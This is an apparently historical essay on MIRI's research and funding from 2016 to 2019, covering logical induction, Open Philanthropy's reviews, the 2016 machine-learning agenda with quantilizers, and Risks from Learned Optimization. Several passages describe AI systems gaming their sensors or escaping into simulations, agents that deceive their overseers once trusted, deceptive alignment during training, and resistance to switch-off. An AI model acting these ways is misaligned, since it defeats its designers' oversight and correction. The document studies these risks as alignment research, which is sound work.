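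Similar reasoning applies to patterns among theorems. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and its running time grows rapidly with its input. Running the program on a particular input proves that case, but may take a very long time. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n, however long the program itself would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them.

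### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The main theorem is that a computer can calculate such prices. One obstacle is that the traders' orders depend on the day's prices, but the reasoner has to choose those prices with the orders in mind. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

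The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, adding another trader from a list each day. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and reduces any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. It then divides the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(k+b), so that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader could make unlimited profit, the combined trader could too. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, so no individual trader can exploit the market.

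Garrabrant and colleagues obtained twelve of their seventeen properties by this method. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that the other ten followed. This is the best argument that the no-exploitation condition captures something important about reasoning. But efficiency was among the properties they failed to achieve.

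### Why nobody can use the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm's running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries out prices, and elsewhere they called it "abysmal". The algorithm is slow because, to enforce the traders' budgets, it considers every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the published theorems, and thirty unrelated sentences already have more than a billion such assignments. It also has to find acceptable prices for many sentences at once.

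There is also no general method for calculating how long to wait for accurate prices, and faster computers would not change this. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. Anyone could then determine whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking the price after the calculated days. If a proof exists, the search eventually finds it. If none exists, the price stays below $1 by some margin forever, and the check eventually finds a price that is too low for a provable sentence. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate the days either.

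The theorems about logical inductors mostly describe what happens eventually, without a useful estimate of when, whereas a scaling law predicts the gain from a particular increase in size. Nobody in 2016 could have used the theorems to predict how capable a large network would be, and no measurement of a network could have refuted them.

### What MIRI wanted the result for

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compared their algorithm to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which no computer can run, but whose basic pattern of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. They hoped logical induction would provide a similar pattern for reasoning about logic. The experts in their version are traders, who don't need to predict anything. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add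 up to far less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what the sentence means.

They also expected the theory to help engineers build reliable systems that reason about themselves. Their example from machine learning was a method of training networks that Kingma and Welling developed in 2013, which researchers can relate to ideal probabilistic reasoning. They hoped engineers might one day relate a practical system to a logical inductor in the same way, but *Logical Induction* is entirely theoretical. Nobody can direct its algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and the algorithm has no way of choosing what to work on next, which any practical agent would need.

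By 2018 MIRI was describing the benefit more modestly. Nate Soares called logical induction a clue to why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, but not a full answer. He said MIRI generally valued results for deconfusion, or clearer thinking, rather than for the engineering power they directly provided. The algorithm's slowness hardly matters for that aim, but outsiders have a much harder time assessing progress toward it because no test score measures clearer thinking.

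Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the same post, recalled that MIRI had tried to make sure the result "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. This precaution makes more sense if a theoretical insight alone might speed up AI considerably than if progress comes mainly from larger training runs, though we can't tell from one anecdote how MIRI's researchers weighed the two.

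### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with risks from advanced AI among its priorities, began assessing MIRI's research before the paper on logical induction was finished. According to its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. One, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason about computations like their own. The other four were about logical uncertainty, including an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy and the still unpublished result on logical induction.

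Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, the lead author of the 2016 speech-recognition experiments on training data, took part in the review as technical advisors. Two of the four reviewed each of the three finished papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. None of them reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains reviews of the three finished papers.

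The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". An exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. After discussion with the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Most of the reviewers had not seen logical induction, so the comparison hardly applies to it.

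The judgement about relevance was more serious for the agenda as a whole. The advisors generally did not think that solving its problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if researchers used deep learning to build transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) within 20 years. People with experience training models had therefore clearly warned of this by 2016, before most of the evidence on scaling existed.

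But the warning was conditional on deep learning producing such systems within 20 years, and it included no estimate of how likely that was. Someone at MIRI could accept the advisors' reasoning, think the condition improbable and continue the mathematical work. Later scaling results made the condition more probable, so anyone who had accepted the warning had a particular reason to follow them.

Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with academic research and very little practical experience of machine learning. It named one exception, the recent recruit Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*. These concerns are good evidence that the distance existed but weaker evidence that it did harm, because Open Philanthropy said its belief that safety research works best alongside advanced machine learning was an intuition.

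Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August of that year, and MIRI (2016) described it as its largest grant so far. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which could have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but the reviews persuaded it to give less. It still made a grant because MIRI had drawn attention to alignment early, because the field had few researchers, and because it was unsure of its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

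MIRI had predicted the poor ratings, telling Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) still called the result a very valuable record of how experts responded. If the ratings were poor for the reason MIRI gave, they reveal little about the quality of the work, but MIRI was then also left without independent evidence that the work was good.

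The complaint about the choice of papers is fairer. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute. A MIRI staff member later said that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper in MIRI's submission that was aimed at academic readers. The sample may therefore have made MIRI's technical ability look worse than it was. It does much less to explain the advisors' doubts about relevance, which were about the research problems rather than the papers.

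### One favourable review and a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, as part of a plan to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. It had made more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom other researchers in the field generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

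MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) highlighted Open Philanthropy's improved opinion of its technical output, but the improvement was limited. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one review, and its advisors' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. It had become more convinced that MIRI's research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. A funder can reasonably support research it expects to fail if there is a small chance of a very large benefit.

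The review shows that at least one excellent machine-learning researcher saw value in MIRI's mathematics, which counts against the simplest claim about distance, that such researchers could see nothing in it. But Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or explain what the reviewer admired, and one enthusiast among a dozen or so expert readers is weak evidence. The reviewer may also have admired the mathematics without expecting it to help with trained networks.

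The grant was for general support and was not tied to logical induction. By its own account, MIRI began to move its main effort to other research that year, so praise for the theorem probably helped fund work the reviewer had not assessed. A later grant added $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy said its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

### Dewey's critique and MIRI's replies

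Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about highly reliable agent design in 2017, before the larger grant. He had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the first review. He shared much of MIRI's starting point, agreeing that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system whose workings they could not describe well enough to trust.

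Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply the description. MIRI wanted a complete account of good reasoning based on a few principles, and he had found no case in which such an account had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. He accepted that one might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's learner, but thought the two sets of concepts might be so different that doing so would not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

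Dewey also treated AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the research, but acknowledged that social factors and poor communication might explain it. He thought they explained why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy. He found this explanation less likely for machine learning because the advisors knew the subject well and other MIRI ideas, such as systems that accept correction, had attracted academic researchers.

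Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. He thought that even with a rough model of human values, a system could recognize that its users would not want it to manipulate or kill them. If it also kept asking them what to do, they could correct its other mistakes. Dewey hoped that important problems would appear early, in weaker systems, but he admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable ones. He also acknowledged that researchers had done very little work on this approach.

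Dewey roughly estimated a 20% chance that a mature theory of highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build the first advanced systems safely if other alignment research made little progress. His estimate fell to about 10% when he allowed for other research. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few others would fund it and it might matter more than he thought. He considered MIRI's existing size about right.

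Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasoning fairly well, but he put less emphasis on unknown dangers. He expected early choices in AI design to have lasting harmful effects, as an early choice in the C programming language did. In the early 1970s, C's designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision was still causing security holes decades later. Soares also doubted that engineers could add a sound understanding of a system's goals late in development. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work, or misbehave so obviously that its developers would not release it, rather than cause a disaster.

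Soares said MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was not meant to prevent one particular accident. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the world must deal with facts it has not observed and consequences it has not worked out, so a theory of both should help people understand many systems. This puzzled Dewey, because Soares had also said that MIRI concentrated on foreseeable kinds of failure. MIRI replied that its researchers did have such failures in mind, including systems that deceive their programmers, and expected better basic theory to help with many of them at once. This answer is coherent, but it makes the theory's usefulness hard to test, because no particular failure would show whether the theory had worked.

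Soares also disagreed about what AIXI showed. He thought it had little influence on practice because it combined ideas that researchers already used, whereas the older theories of Bayes and Pearl had proved useful in AI. The examples of Bayes and Pearl show that basic theory can matter, but not that logical induction is a theory of that kind. Dewey's doubt was also specifically about complete theories built from principles.

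Much of Dewey's remaining hope for highly reliable agent design came from the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the systems of 2017, so each later sign that larger versions of those systems would keep improving should have made him even less hopeful. Soares expected the theory to apply to any system that reasons about the world, so the same evidence gave him less reason to abandon it. Dewey said that serious attempts to apply such a theory to real AI systems would be most likely to raise his confidence. For the systems then in use, that meant working with trained models, and Open Philanthropy had identified only one person at MIRI with much experience of them.

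## The 2016 machine-learning agenda and the shortage of machine-learning researchers

Jessica Taylor led MIRI's first attempt to work on the kind of system that laboratories were training. She was the one MIRI researcher whose machine-learning experience Open Philanthropy had singled out. MIRI (2016) announced the project on May 4. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year and the rest on MIRI's earlier mathematical work. Later in 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's second research agenda.

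The 2014 agenda left open whether advanced AI would resemble current machine learning. The new project examined what would follow if it did. Taylor wrote in the announcement that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural-network methods could be very powerful and general. MIRI was therefore publicly taking this possibility seriously 19 months before the Baidu team published its measurements. A commenter on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, which Nate Soares posted that October, called the scenario relatively pessimistic. In it, people have little time before AI matches them in general reasoning, and the technology is not much more principled than deep learning.

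The choice puzzled some supporters, because MIRI had promised to work on what other researchers neglected. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public in October, Taylor replied that these topics were still neglected, even though machine learning as a whole was crowded. She argued that if AI came soon, less safety research would exist by then, so extra work aimed at that case was more valuable. She also found it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how people might train a system with feedback.

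### The eight problems

MIRI mainly limited the project to systems that carry out one bounded task, such as building a house, and then stop. It set aside systems that try to improve the whole world over the long term.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training examples do not settle a new case, and ask a person |
| Robust human imitation | Do a difficult task the way a trusted person would |
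| Informed oversight | Give human supervisors what they need to judge the system's work |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Aim the system at the state of the world instead of its sensor readings |
| Conservative concepts | Learn a concept from examples without including bizarre borderline cases |
| Impact measures | Discourage large and unnecessary side effects |
| Mild optimization | Stop once the job is done well enough |
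| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources |

Several of these problems came from the 2014 agenda, but Taylor and colleagues now started from what a trained system might contain. The problem of environmental goals is an example. Suppose engineers want a system to put a sandwich in a room. They train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. It could satisfy all three by holding a printed photograph in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

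Taylor and colleagues suggested having the system learn a short numerical summary of each state of the world, φ(S), that lets it predict what it would observe after various actions. Engineers would put a real sandwich in the room, record the resulting state G, and reward states whose summaries are close to φ(G). A photograph of a sandwich would then score badly, because moving the camera would reveal it. But the system could plug its sensors into a simulated world where every future observation looks right, and the summary would not distinguish this from success. They therefore proposed that φ should change only slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the system can still observe that there is no sandwich, so its summary is far from φ(G) and could not jump there in one step.

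In the diamond problem of 2014, MIRI's researchers had assumed unlimited computing power. In this approach, the goal depends instead on features that a learner with limited computing power would develop anyway. Taylor and colleagues did not prove that the method works, and said it needed theoretical and empirical study.

### Choosing at random from the best 10%

Taylor had already worked out a partial answer to the problem of mild optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the quantilizer, with the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A conventional design, a maximizer, picks the action with the highest expected earnings. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over ordinary actions, ranks them by expected earnings, and picks at random from the best ones.

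Suppose an ordinary trader is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 trading plans. Two of the plans would crash the market, and the designers do not know which. The trader has a 0.2% chance of picking one of the two. A quantilizer set to 10% picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans. In the worst case, both disastrous plans are among those 100, and the chance of a crash is 2%. It cannot be higher, because the quantilizer raises the probability of any plan at most tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

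In general, if the quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of ordinary actions,

P(disaster with the quantilizer) ≤ P(disaster with ordinary actions) / q

With q at 0.1, a rare disaster becomes at most ten times as likely, and the average damage at most ten times as large. Nobody has to recognise or even imagine the dangerous plans, as long as they are rare among ordinary actions. A smaller q makes the system better at its task but weakens the protection.

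| Share sampled | Plans left | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.1% (a maximizer) | 1 | 100% |

Taylor and colleagues added that quantilizing is the best possible strategy if the designers know only that ordinary actions do little hidden harm on average, and pessimistically assume that the harm comes from whichever actions would be least convenient.

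The protection weakens with repeated use and on difficult tasks. Over 100 independent choices, a 2% risk each time adds up to an 87% chance of at least one crash, compared with 18% for the ordinary trader. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer that usually succeeds has to sample from about the best millionth of plans, which makes the limit on its risk of disaster a million times looser. Taylor and colleagues considered the choice of distribution the main difficulty, because actions drawn from the whole distribution have to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

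One natural source of such a distribution is a network trained to imitate people. Safety researchers later applied the rule to human demonstrations by having the system rank them and imitate only the best. Any error in the network's imitation carries over to the quantilizer. If the network chooses disastrous actions five times as often as people do, a 10% quantilizer may choose them fifty times as often. Evidence that larger networks imitate people more accurately is therefore relevant to how useful a quantilizer would be.

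### Strict guarantees and imitation

The agenda's standard of success was still mathematical. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that would seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. One existing method, "knows what it knows" learning, came close to this. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still looks plausible, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person.

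Taylor and colleagues illustrated this with an old parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to classify brightness instead. A "knows what it knows" learner would keep one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness. If it were shown an American tank in the sun, it would detect that the two hypotheses gave conflicting answers and request help. Under the right conditions, such a learner makes only a limited number of requests and no critical errors. But researchers knew efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee required one of the hypotheses to be correct. Taylor and colleagues suggested extending the method to neural networks, which were notoriously overconfident by default. Nobody could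 offer guarantees this strict for a large network, so researchers who insisted on them would tend to study small, simple learners.

The 2016 agenda's proposal for human imitation was close to what language models later did. It described a system that receives a written question, has a large collection of earlier questions with one person's answers, and must reply as that person would. It also discussed training the system either by having a second network try to tell its answers from human ones or by using a variational autoencoder, a method Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. The agenda left open whether imitation could be extended to tasks as hard as designing a new jet engine. Imitating an engineer might require learning a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be harder than learning engineering directly.

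GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained to continue text written mostly by people, later provided evidence on this question, though not the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues wanted. Anyone still working on this part of the agenda in 2019 would have had a professional reason to study GPT-2 closely, but the agenda's original researchers had stopped working on it about two years earlier.

### How the work ended

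Taylor officially led the agenda but spent most of her time on other work. In the autumn of 2016 she helped write *Logical Induction*. She then worked on the disagreements between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, and after that on strategy. In a personal statement, she said that progress had been slow and that she was no longer working on the agenda's problems. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed the statement among new research.

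MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. In its review of that year, MIRI (2018) said that the researchers who had worked on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms, and that this was the main reason its spending differed from its plan. Sustained work seems to have ended by about the middle of 2017, little more than a year after MIRI announced the agenda. MIRI never formally cancelled the agenda, and it held a workshop on it in 2017. It still called the problems highly important and said it returned to them regularly, but it had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

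Taylor's own explanation was mainly that the problems were very hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and possibly solvable. But she was not sure that the problem of environmental goals even had a precise mathematical statement, whereas researchers in logical uncertainty had started with a strong intuition that a solution existed and could recognise a good one. She also strongly preferred theory to experiment, and these problems had turned out not to suit a purely theoretical approach. She had come to think that some of the central ones were philosophically confused, so that formalising current ideas would fail.

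None of this was an argument that neural networks would disappoint. Taylor kept thinking about how to use machine-learning systems safely and still recommended the paper to newcomers. MIRI had chosen problems about trained systems but tried to solve them largely without training any. The first part of the claim about MIRI, that its choice of problems kept it away from scaling, therefore doesn't explain this episode well, and its preferred methods explain more.

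### MIRI's own progress scores

MIRI rated its public research each year on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the scores for 2015 and 2016, and its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives those for 2017.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work on world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 |
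| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI classified most of its work on the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification, the two areas with the lowest scores. Soares had expected each to score 3 for 2016. He had expected Vingean reflection to score only 1, but it scored 4.

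The comparison has limited value because MIRI graded itself and scored each area only on its largest result. The 2015 figures predate the machine-learning agenda. In 2016, the agenda's leader put much of her effort into *Logical Induction*, the year's main success, which is in a different row of the table. The scores therefore can't separate the difficulty of the problems from the small amount of work they received. The 2017 figures also leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and MIRI began keeping more of its work private that year.

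Even so, these numbers were a good reason for MIRI to put more people on the mathematics. By 2018 MIRI no longer listed the agenda's problems under their own heading. It planned to put any progress closer to machine learning than to agent foundations in a category called "other", for which Scott Garrabrant predicted a score of 2.

### Whom MIRI hired

Soares and Benja Fallenstein joined the research team in 2014, followed by LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant in 2015. In the October 2016 question session, Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who can think about difficult philosophical problems and formalise parts of them mathematically. Most AI researchers, she said, ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome. MIRI asked how to achieve the outcome given some capability, such as unlimited computing power or an extremely powerful machine-learning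 system. Researchers working this way could assume that large networks would succeed and still have no reason to run one.

Recruiting for agent foundations was also difficult. Soares wrote in 2018 that the work had depended on finding an unusual kind of mathematician, and MIRI said that it had required new researchers to be an extremely close match in research taste. Skill in training neural networks was not required and did little to qualify someone for the work.

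MIRI tried to recruit for the machine-learning agenda. In October 2016 Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said that Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász had agreed to join. They would focus more on agent foundations, so he hoped the next couple of recruits would work on machine learning. MIRI was giving priority to people who could write well and quickly. By July 2017 it had added Demski, Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as full-time researchers, but work on the machine-learning agenda still declined.

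In its fundraiser at the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) said it was looking for exceptional software engineers, "particularly ones with machine learning experience", for new research that involved more programming. It was willing to pay whatever salary a suitable applicant needed. Of the first two engineers it named, one had worked on Google's database of facts and the other at a search company. A year later, MIRI (2018) told applicants they didn't need a doctorate, an explicit background in machine learning or research experience. It wanted capable people who naturally think in mathematics or code.

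MIRI did not require its own applicants to have machine-learning experience, but it helped other people acquire it. Its AI Safety Retraining Program, which Open Philanthropy funded in June 2018, gave people grants to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into safety work more easily. This suggests that MIRI thought the field needed more people with these skills. Three months is enough to learn how to train standard models, but it is probably too short to develop a sense of how much a model improves when it becomes a hundred times larger. Few people outside the big laboratories could run the experiments needed to learn that.

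### MIRI's share of the field

MIRI was a small organisation throughout. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, $1.73 million in 2016, just under $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018. It was important in the early field partly because there were few other organisations in it, but this was changing quickly. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, divided about $7 million among 37 research projects on making AI safe and beneficial. One of the larger grants funded MIRI's agenda, but most recipients were at universities.

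In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. That October it awarded MIRI $3.75 million, also over three years. OpenAI's grant supported the whole laboratory, so the two sums do not measure spending on safety research. Still, Open Philanthropy, which had doubted the relevance of MIRI's mathematics, was giving far more money to an organisation that trained large models. From 2017 on, therefore, MIRI's choice of staff can explain its own view of scaling much better than it can explain the view of the whole field.

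### Safety researchers who trained models

In June 2016, after MIRI had announced its project but before it published its paper, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five problems that might lead a learning system to cause accidents. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. The other three problems were how to supervise a system when human feedback is limited, how a system can explore safely, and how it can cope with conditions unlike those of its training.

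Most of these problems overlapped with the MIRI agenda. Taylor and colleagues said that their problem of ambiguous training data posed the same technical challenge as one of the five, and that conversations with Christiano, who worked on both papers, had inspired some of their topics. MIRI's announcement had also thanked Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt for discussions. The people at MIRI who chose the problems were thus in regular contact with people who trained networks. Taylor and colleagues saw the main difference as being that they looked for broad, less explored questions, while Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on current systems and could build on existing research. MIRI responded to *Concrete Problems* by spending less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on collaboration with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

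In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify as a formula. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each. A network learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to do what the network predicted the person would prefer. That year Leike and colleagues at DeepMind also built small grid-shaped worlds to test safety problems, including harmful side effects and resistance to being switched off. Neither of the two standard learning algorithms they tested handled the problems satisfactorily. Olah and his colleagues at Google developed ways to show what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to.

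The grid worlds are the most informative comparison because two of their problems were closely related to impact measures and instrumental incentives, which MIRI's researchers had found hard to advance by theory. Solving a problem in a tiny world doesn't guarantee that the solution will work in a far more capable system, and MIRI wanted such guarantees. But the experiments gave researchers something to improve on when nobody knew what theorem to prove.

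Amodei's later work bears most directly on scaling. He moved to OpenAI in 2016 and helped to write *AI and compute*, the GPT-2 paper, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling-laws paper, and the GPT-3 paper. He was a safety researcher with experience of training models, and he both took the evidence about scaling seriously and helped to produce it. This supports the idea that such experience mattered but does not prove it, since people who already believed in large models had a reason to join a laboratory that was building them. If Gwern was right about Google Brain and DeepMind, such experience was also not enough by itself.

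### A theory of trained networks without experiments

In June 2019, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper is the best counterexample to the claim that MIRI's theoretical style kept it from thinking about trained networks. MIRI had announced it in 2018, under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem", as an example of where its agent-foundations work was going.

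Part of its background was a question about Solomonoff's ideal learner, which considers programs that could, in principle, contain intelligent agents. Such an agent could predict accurately for a long time so that the learner relies on it, then make a false prediction when it would benefit. Taylor, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were working on this problem in early 2017, and it became part of a new MIRI research area on systems whose internal processes pursue unintended goals.

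Hubinger and colleagues considered a similar danger in networks that people could actually train. Gradient descent reduces a network's error however the network produces its answers, so it might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks the best one by its own standard. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its standard could agree with the designers' measure of error on every training example and differ from it elsewhere. They called the problem of getting the two to match inner alignment.

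In the most worrying case, the network has learned that it is in training and that poor performance would lead to changes in its goal. It then has a reason to perform well until training ends, whatever its goal is. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. They thought mesa-optimizers were more likely to arise when a task is varied enough for planning to beat a fixed set of responses, and when a model can represent a wide range of algorithms, as larger models generally can. On this argument, a steadily falling loss makes the danger greater, and it gives no warning because a deceptive network would score as well as an honest one.

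Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments and could not say how likely any of this was. Partial support came in 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a network that had learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network still ran skilfully to the right and often ignored it. The experiment shows that a trained system can keep its abilities while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that the network contains an internal search of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described.

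The paper became a standard reference in work on trained networks, which shows that researchers could say something useful about models without training any. But its argument assumed only that networks would become very capable. A reader could follow it without knowing how fast networks were improving, which the scaling results measured.

### Cause or result

MIRI's shortage of machine-learning researchers began mainly because of the problems it chose to study. Its 2014 agenda favoured problems that ordinary AI research was not working on, and MIRI then looked for people with the philosophical and mathematical taste to work on them. Researchers who wanted to train networks had little reason to apply and would have found little there to work with.

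From 2016 the shortage also became a cause of MIRI's distance from empirical machine learning. When MIRI decided to prepare for advanced AI based on machine learning, it relied on three people, and their leader preferred theory. The agenda did not continue after they left. In July 2017 MIRI said that its research priorities had shifted somewhat, reflecting who had joined and who had left. With more researchers used to running experiments, it might have tested ideas about mild optimization or side effects on small networks. Taylor and colleagues had proposed one such test, a set of worlds resembling Atari games with glitches that an excessively clever player could exploit.

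Competition from richer laboratories probably made practising machine-learning researchers harder to hire, and MIRI's offer to pay whatever an applicant needed suggests that it knew this. But a lack of applicants cannot fully explain the shortage, because by the end of 2018 MIRI had money and was recruiting quickly for programming-heavy work, yet still did not require machine-learning experience.

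## The private research programme of 2017 to 2020

In April 2017 MIRI announced that it would spend the year exploring new, very preliminary research directions and keep this work private until at least late 2017. Its senior staff had recently concluded that AI with human-level general abilities might arrive sooner than they had thought. On the day of the announcement, MIRI advertised for software engineers to build and test quick prototypes of safety ideas related to machine learning (MIRI, 2017). The mathematical work on agent foundations continued, but according to MIRI (2020), the new research was the organisation's largest focus over the next few years.

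### Why MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent

That December, MIRI (2017) explained the purpose of its research by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. People would need a long, stable period to work out what such a future should look like. To get one, they would first have to end the danger that somebody builds an AI system that destroys humanity. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to have a limited AI system carry out a few specific scientific and engineering tasks. The system's developers would have to know which problem each part was solving and how the parts worked together, much as security experts can explain why a well-built program has no hidden weaknesses. MIRI expected that most designs would take years of extra work to align if developers began that work only after building them, so it wanted the first very capable systems to be ones people could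 understand from the start.

Networks trained by gradient descent do not meet this standard, because engineers usually cannot state the rules a trained network follows. MIRI could object to gradient descent on these grounds and still consider it very powerful. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. He thought human-level AI was especially likely to cause a catastrophe if developers built it with brute-force methods that are hard to interpret.

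### Three research themes

In November 2018 Soares gave the first detailed public description of the new programme. Its most ambitious theme was a new foundation for optimisation, meaning a general procedure for finding solutions that score well. Gradient descent is such a procedure, and it is useful partly because it can train a network to translate, recognise speech or play a game. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable that people could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to beat existing methods on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Soares admitted that many ways of seeking a new foundation were foolish or doomed, but he thought MIRI's had a chance.

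Another theme was finding parts of thinking that could be made transparent. Early AI researchers wrote their systems' rules by hand, which made the rules readable but the systems brittle. Soares did not want to return to that approach or to ignore the kind of processing in neural networks, where no single number stands for an idea.

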